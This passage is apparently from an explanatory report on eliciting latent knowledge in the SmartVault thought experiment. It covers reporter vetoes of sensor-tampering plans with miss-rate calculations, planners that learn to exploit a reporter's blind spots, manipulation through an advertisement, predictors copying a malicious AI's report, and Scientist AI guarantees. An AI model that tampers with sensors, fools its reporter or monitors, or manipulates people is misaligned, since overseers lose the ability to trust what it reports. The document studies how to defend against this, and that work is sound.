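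Sometimes the owner has to ask about earlier events too. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that puts a strawberry on a plate. If the AI built the object from scratch, people may be unsure whether it counts as a strawberry. But they can ask whether it came from a plant, whether that plant grew from another plant's seed, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

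These questions give no protection when the ordinary explanation is chance. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. ARC would accept the answer "he picked it at random". If the machines instead make him say that the capital of France is Paris, "he learned it at school" would be false, so an honest reporter should not give that explanation.

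### Using the answers to choose

The simplest way to use the answers is as a veto. The planner takes the highest-rated plan for which the reporter gives a reassuring answer to every question. This can allow plans that nobody understands, unlike a rule that allows only plans a reviewer can read.

In the earlier search over 100,000 plans, ten tampering plans were rated above all 200 plans that protect the diamond. A perfect reporter would veto the ten. Suppose instead that the reporter never rejects a protecting plan but misses each tampering plan with probability $m$, independently of the others. The planner will choose a tampering plan if the reporter misses even one, which has probability

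$$1-(1-m)^{10}.$$

This is about 65% if the reporter misses 10% of tampering plans, and about 10% if it misses 1%.

The owner could instead pick at random from the approved plans rated above 0.9. With a 10% miss rate, the reporter approves one tampering plan on average, along with the 200 plans that protect the diamond, so the chance of picking a tampering plan is about 0.5%. The table also shows a search ten times larger, with 2,000 protecting plans and 100 tampering plans.

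| Plans searched | Miss rate | Chance that the highest-rated approved plan tampers | Chance that a random approved plan tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 65% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 10% | almost 100% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1% | 63% | 0.05% |

A planner that takes the highest-rated approved plan will find any mistake the reporter makes, and a larger search gives the reporter more chances to make one. To keep the risk at 10%, the miss rate has to fall about tenfold each time the search grows tenfold. Picking an approved plan at random doesn't get riskier as the search grows, because the risk depends only on the proportion of approved plans that tamper.

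Picking an approved plan at random means giving up the one with the best predicted video, but that loss is small here. If protecting plans keep the diamond on 95% of nights and tampering plans always lose it, a random pick at a 10% miss rate keeps the diamond about 94.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for the highest-rated approved plan. The advantage is smaller when protecting plans are scarce. If only one plan protected the diamond and ten tampered, the random pick would choose a tampering plan about 38% of the time.

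The risk also depends on what the owner does after a rejection. If the reporter checks only the highest-rated plan, and the owner falls back on ordinary locks if the reporter rejects it, a 10% miss rate means a 10% chance of tampering. The chance reaches 65% only if the owner keeps going down the list until a plan passes. Since this reporter raises no false alarms, the first rejection shows that the top of the list contains tampering, which is a good reason to stop.

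If all ten tampering plans used the same trick, the reporter might miss either all of them or none. There would then be a 10% chance that the highest-rated approved plan tampers, no matter how many plans were searched. But if the reporter missed the trick, it would probably miss it every night, and in every other vault that used the same reporter.

The example also assumes that the planner never learned what the reporter misses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 post from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper's output directly trains it, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of that output. If the planner used the reporter's answers to refine its plans, it could move towards the tampering plans that the reporter misses, and a miss rate measured on other plans would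 no longer apply. Developers should therefore use the answers to reject finished plans, not to guide the planner's search or training.

### Plans that reach into the far future

The owner can judge what happens to a diamond overnight, but some plans would have effects for decades. To judge those effects, people might need concepts they don't yet have, and narrow elicitation can't supply them. Under ARC's proposal, a form of *indirect normativity*, people would judge only the near future and leave later questions to later versions of themselves.

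Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock the owner's front door. Each choice leads to a slightly different version of the owner tomorrow. The owner asks the reporter about both, learns that one has eaten and the other has missed a meal, and chooses which of them to trust with the next decision. Before acting, the AI predicts whom that person would choose for the day after, whom the next person would choose, and so on for many steps. If $H_t$ is the person chosen at step $t$, then $H_{t+1}$ is the person $H_t$ would most like to delegate to. The AI then takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

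This approach is attractive because each person answers only ordinary questions, such as whether somebody is fed and unhurt. The AI also doesn't need to know what people in the distant future will want, only that they would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. It should therefore keep people safe, gather resources and leave the big decisions open. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can do all of this at once, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide what they want.

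Small errors could add up over such a long chain. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing control to somebody with badly distorted judgement, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years would be about two in three. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already take this risk, because their daily choices affect who they become. That is a fair reply as long as AI doesn't make each choice riskier.

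An AI might also find it easier to make future people pleased with anything than to serve them well. ARC proposes having the people in one predicted future judge a different one, so that making people easy to please does not improve the rating of their own future. Christiano and colleagues think this basic idea can probably work, although the judges may not share the preferences of the people in the future they judge.

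### Subtle manipulation

ARC admits that delegation can miss manipulation that the person never notices. Suppose somebody watches a ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A brilliant marketer chose the advertisement to have this effect. The person never noticed anything wrong, so their earlier self would have approved of each step.

Narrow elicitation would miss this. It can reveal that people are dead when the video shows them happy. But it treats influences that people can't understand as chance, so it can't distinguish random influences on a person's opinions from a plan to change those opinions.

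Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a remedy that doesn't require the AI to report the manipulation. Suppose a person could have seen any one of 1,000 advertisements and had no prior preference among them. One would persuade the person to favour a world full of paperclips, while the other 999 would leave them thinking it was a bad outcome. If the AI gives equal weight to all 1,000 possible versions of the person, the one who favours paperclips counts for only 0.1% of the total, so the AI has little reason to help bring about that world.

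This requires the AI to predict how people would have turned out after events that never happened. A planner makes similar predictions when it compares its own possible actions, but they are harder to make when another agent chose the advertisement. Christiano and colleagues say this may take more than a solution to ELK.

The average can also be wrong. Suppose people think clearly only in ordinary air, and any small change in its composition slowly damages their judgement without anyone noticing. Most versions of a person across many possible atmospheres would then have poor judgement, and the average would mostly reflect their conclusions. ARC would give more weight to the conditions most like those people have always lived in, but the AI would have to recognise which changes matter. Christiano and colleagues call the approach their current best guess and say that much more work is needed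 to tell whether it is viable.

### Might elicitation be easy, or avoidable?

Christiano and colleagues had not met anyone who thought ELK could be a real problem in practice but safe to leave unsolved. They imagine AI systems building a complicated factory while people can't tell whether it makes machines designed to kill them. The optimists they describe expect either that elicitation will be easy or that people can manage with weaker AI systems.

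The best argument that honest answers will be easy to get is that the predictor has already worked out what is happening, so an honest answer may be the simplest one for training to find. The same argument is behind easy-to-hard generalisation. The experiments with weak supervisors and probes give it some support, but none tested knowledge that people lack. ARC replies that theory is useful even if the optimists are right, because it identifies failures for experimenters to look for and suggests methods to try if the usual ones stop working.

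The second group would use only AI systems whose work people can check with methods such as debate. These systems would only have to be good enough to help solve alignment, or to reach some other stable position, before anyone built something stronger, and they would not have to be safe at every level of ability. This is sensible if developers can agree to wait, but ARC worries that rapid progress or poor coordination could bring stronger systems into use too soon. The plan also relies on people being able to judge the weaker systems' safety research, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

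### Predicting without planning

Hubinger and colleagues agree that planning directly with a predictor would probably require access to its latent knowledge. They propose *conditioning* the predictor instead of searching through thousands of actions for the one with the best-looking result. Conditioning means giving the predictor an observation and asking what else somebody would observe in a world where that observation was made. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report written a year later.

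They think this could provide useful work at or slightly above human level. They also expect a system to be easier to train safely for prediction than for most other goals, because prediction is so simple. But the system must really be a predictor, making each prediction as accurate as possible without choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict.

Users can specify only what someone observes, not what is really the case, and this applies to text as much as to video. Suppose a user asks for a report from next year that solves a very hard problem. The predictor gives a 1% chance that people will write such a report and a 10% chance that an AI will, and the two never happen together. If the report exists, the chance that an AI wrote it is 10/11, or about 91%. If that AI is malicious, an accurate predictor will reproduce its malicious report. Hubinger and colleagues consider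 this potentially fatal and propose conditions that make human authors more likely, such as a world without advanced AI. A web address or date on the report would help, but somebody could fake it.

Conditioning can also turn back into planning. If a user generates 1,000 reports and builds whatever the most impressive one recommends, they are again searching for the best-looking output. For the SmartVault, the method might produce good advice on locks from a predicted expert, but the owner would still have to judge it.

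### Systems designed to be honest

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, early 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another estimates the probability that a statement is true. The system treats "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as different statements, because the truth of X is only one possible cause of someone writing it, and the writer's intentions are another. This should let users ask about the facts instead of what a person would say about them. The system could also act as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

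Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train the predictor only on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. A second component, the *explainer*, puts possible reasons into ordinary language, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Because these estimates affect the final answer, training penalises a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion.

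Their main theorem concerns predictors that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail. It groups predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ a limit on how much training can multiply that share. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

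If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous within each group, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. These figures are invented. The safety case depends on whether the dangerous share and the multiplier are both small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that causing a difficult harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, a pattern that nothing in training rewards. They therefore think their guarantee doesn't need a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They acknowledge that a predictor might have beliefs it can't express in language, but argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only if it showed up in the explanations or produced the same rare pattern of errors.

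The argument fits the SmartVault poorly, because a single mistaken answer could lose the diamond. The predictor's errors wouldn't have to be coordinated, since the planner could search for a plan that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, adversarial questions or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Safety is also relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, and such a reasoner might not recognise every danger. The 2025 paper had already warned that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the risks of goal-seeking AI.

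The design is also incomplete because it specifies what the process that separates claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Even so, developers could stop rewarding a system for pleasing people without accepting the whole safety argument, and this would remove one reason for the system to give false answers.

### Aiming at the diamond instead of the rating

Some alignment researchers think the mistake comes earlier, in building a system that aims for the highest rating. Such a system can succeed directly by finding plans that fool the judge, and if an honest reporter is added, it just has to fool the reporter as well. Similarly, if two guards watch the same screens, one whose bonus depends on clean footage has a reason to learn how to fake it, but one who wants the diamond to be safe does not.

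These critics accept comparing a few plans. Someone who thinks of three and takes the most promising may choose badly, but the critics' objection is to searching a huge number of possibilities for whatever looks best. They would rather train an AI to care about the diamond itself, so that it uses its intelligence to avoid being fooled, though it could still make mistakes.

Nobody yet knows how to train this motive reliably. On ordinary nights, an AI that wants the diamond to be safe behaves just like one that wants a high rating, so developers can't tell from its behaviour which one they have. They would have to learn its aims from its internal workings, which is another problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The critics can answer that the lack of a proven alternative doesn't make it safe to search for the highest rating. An owner who accepts this can at least have the planner consider fewer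 plans, which made tampering much rarer in the earlier example even without a reporter.
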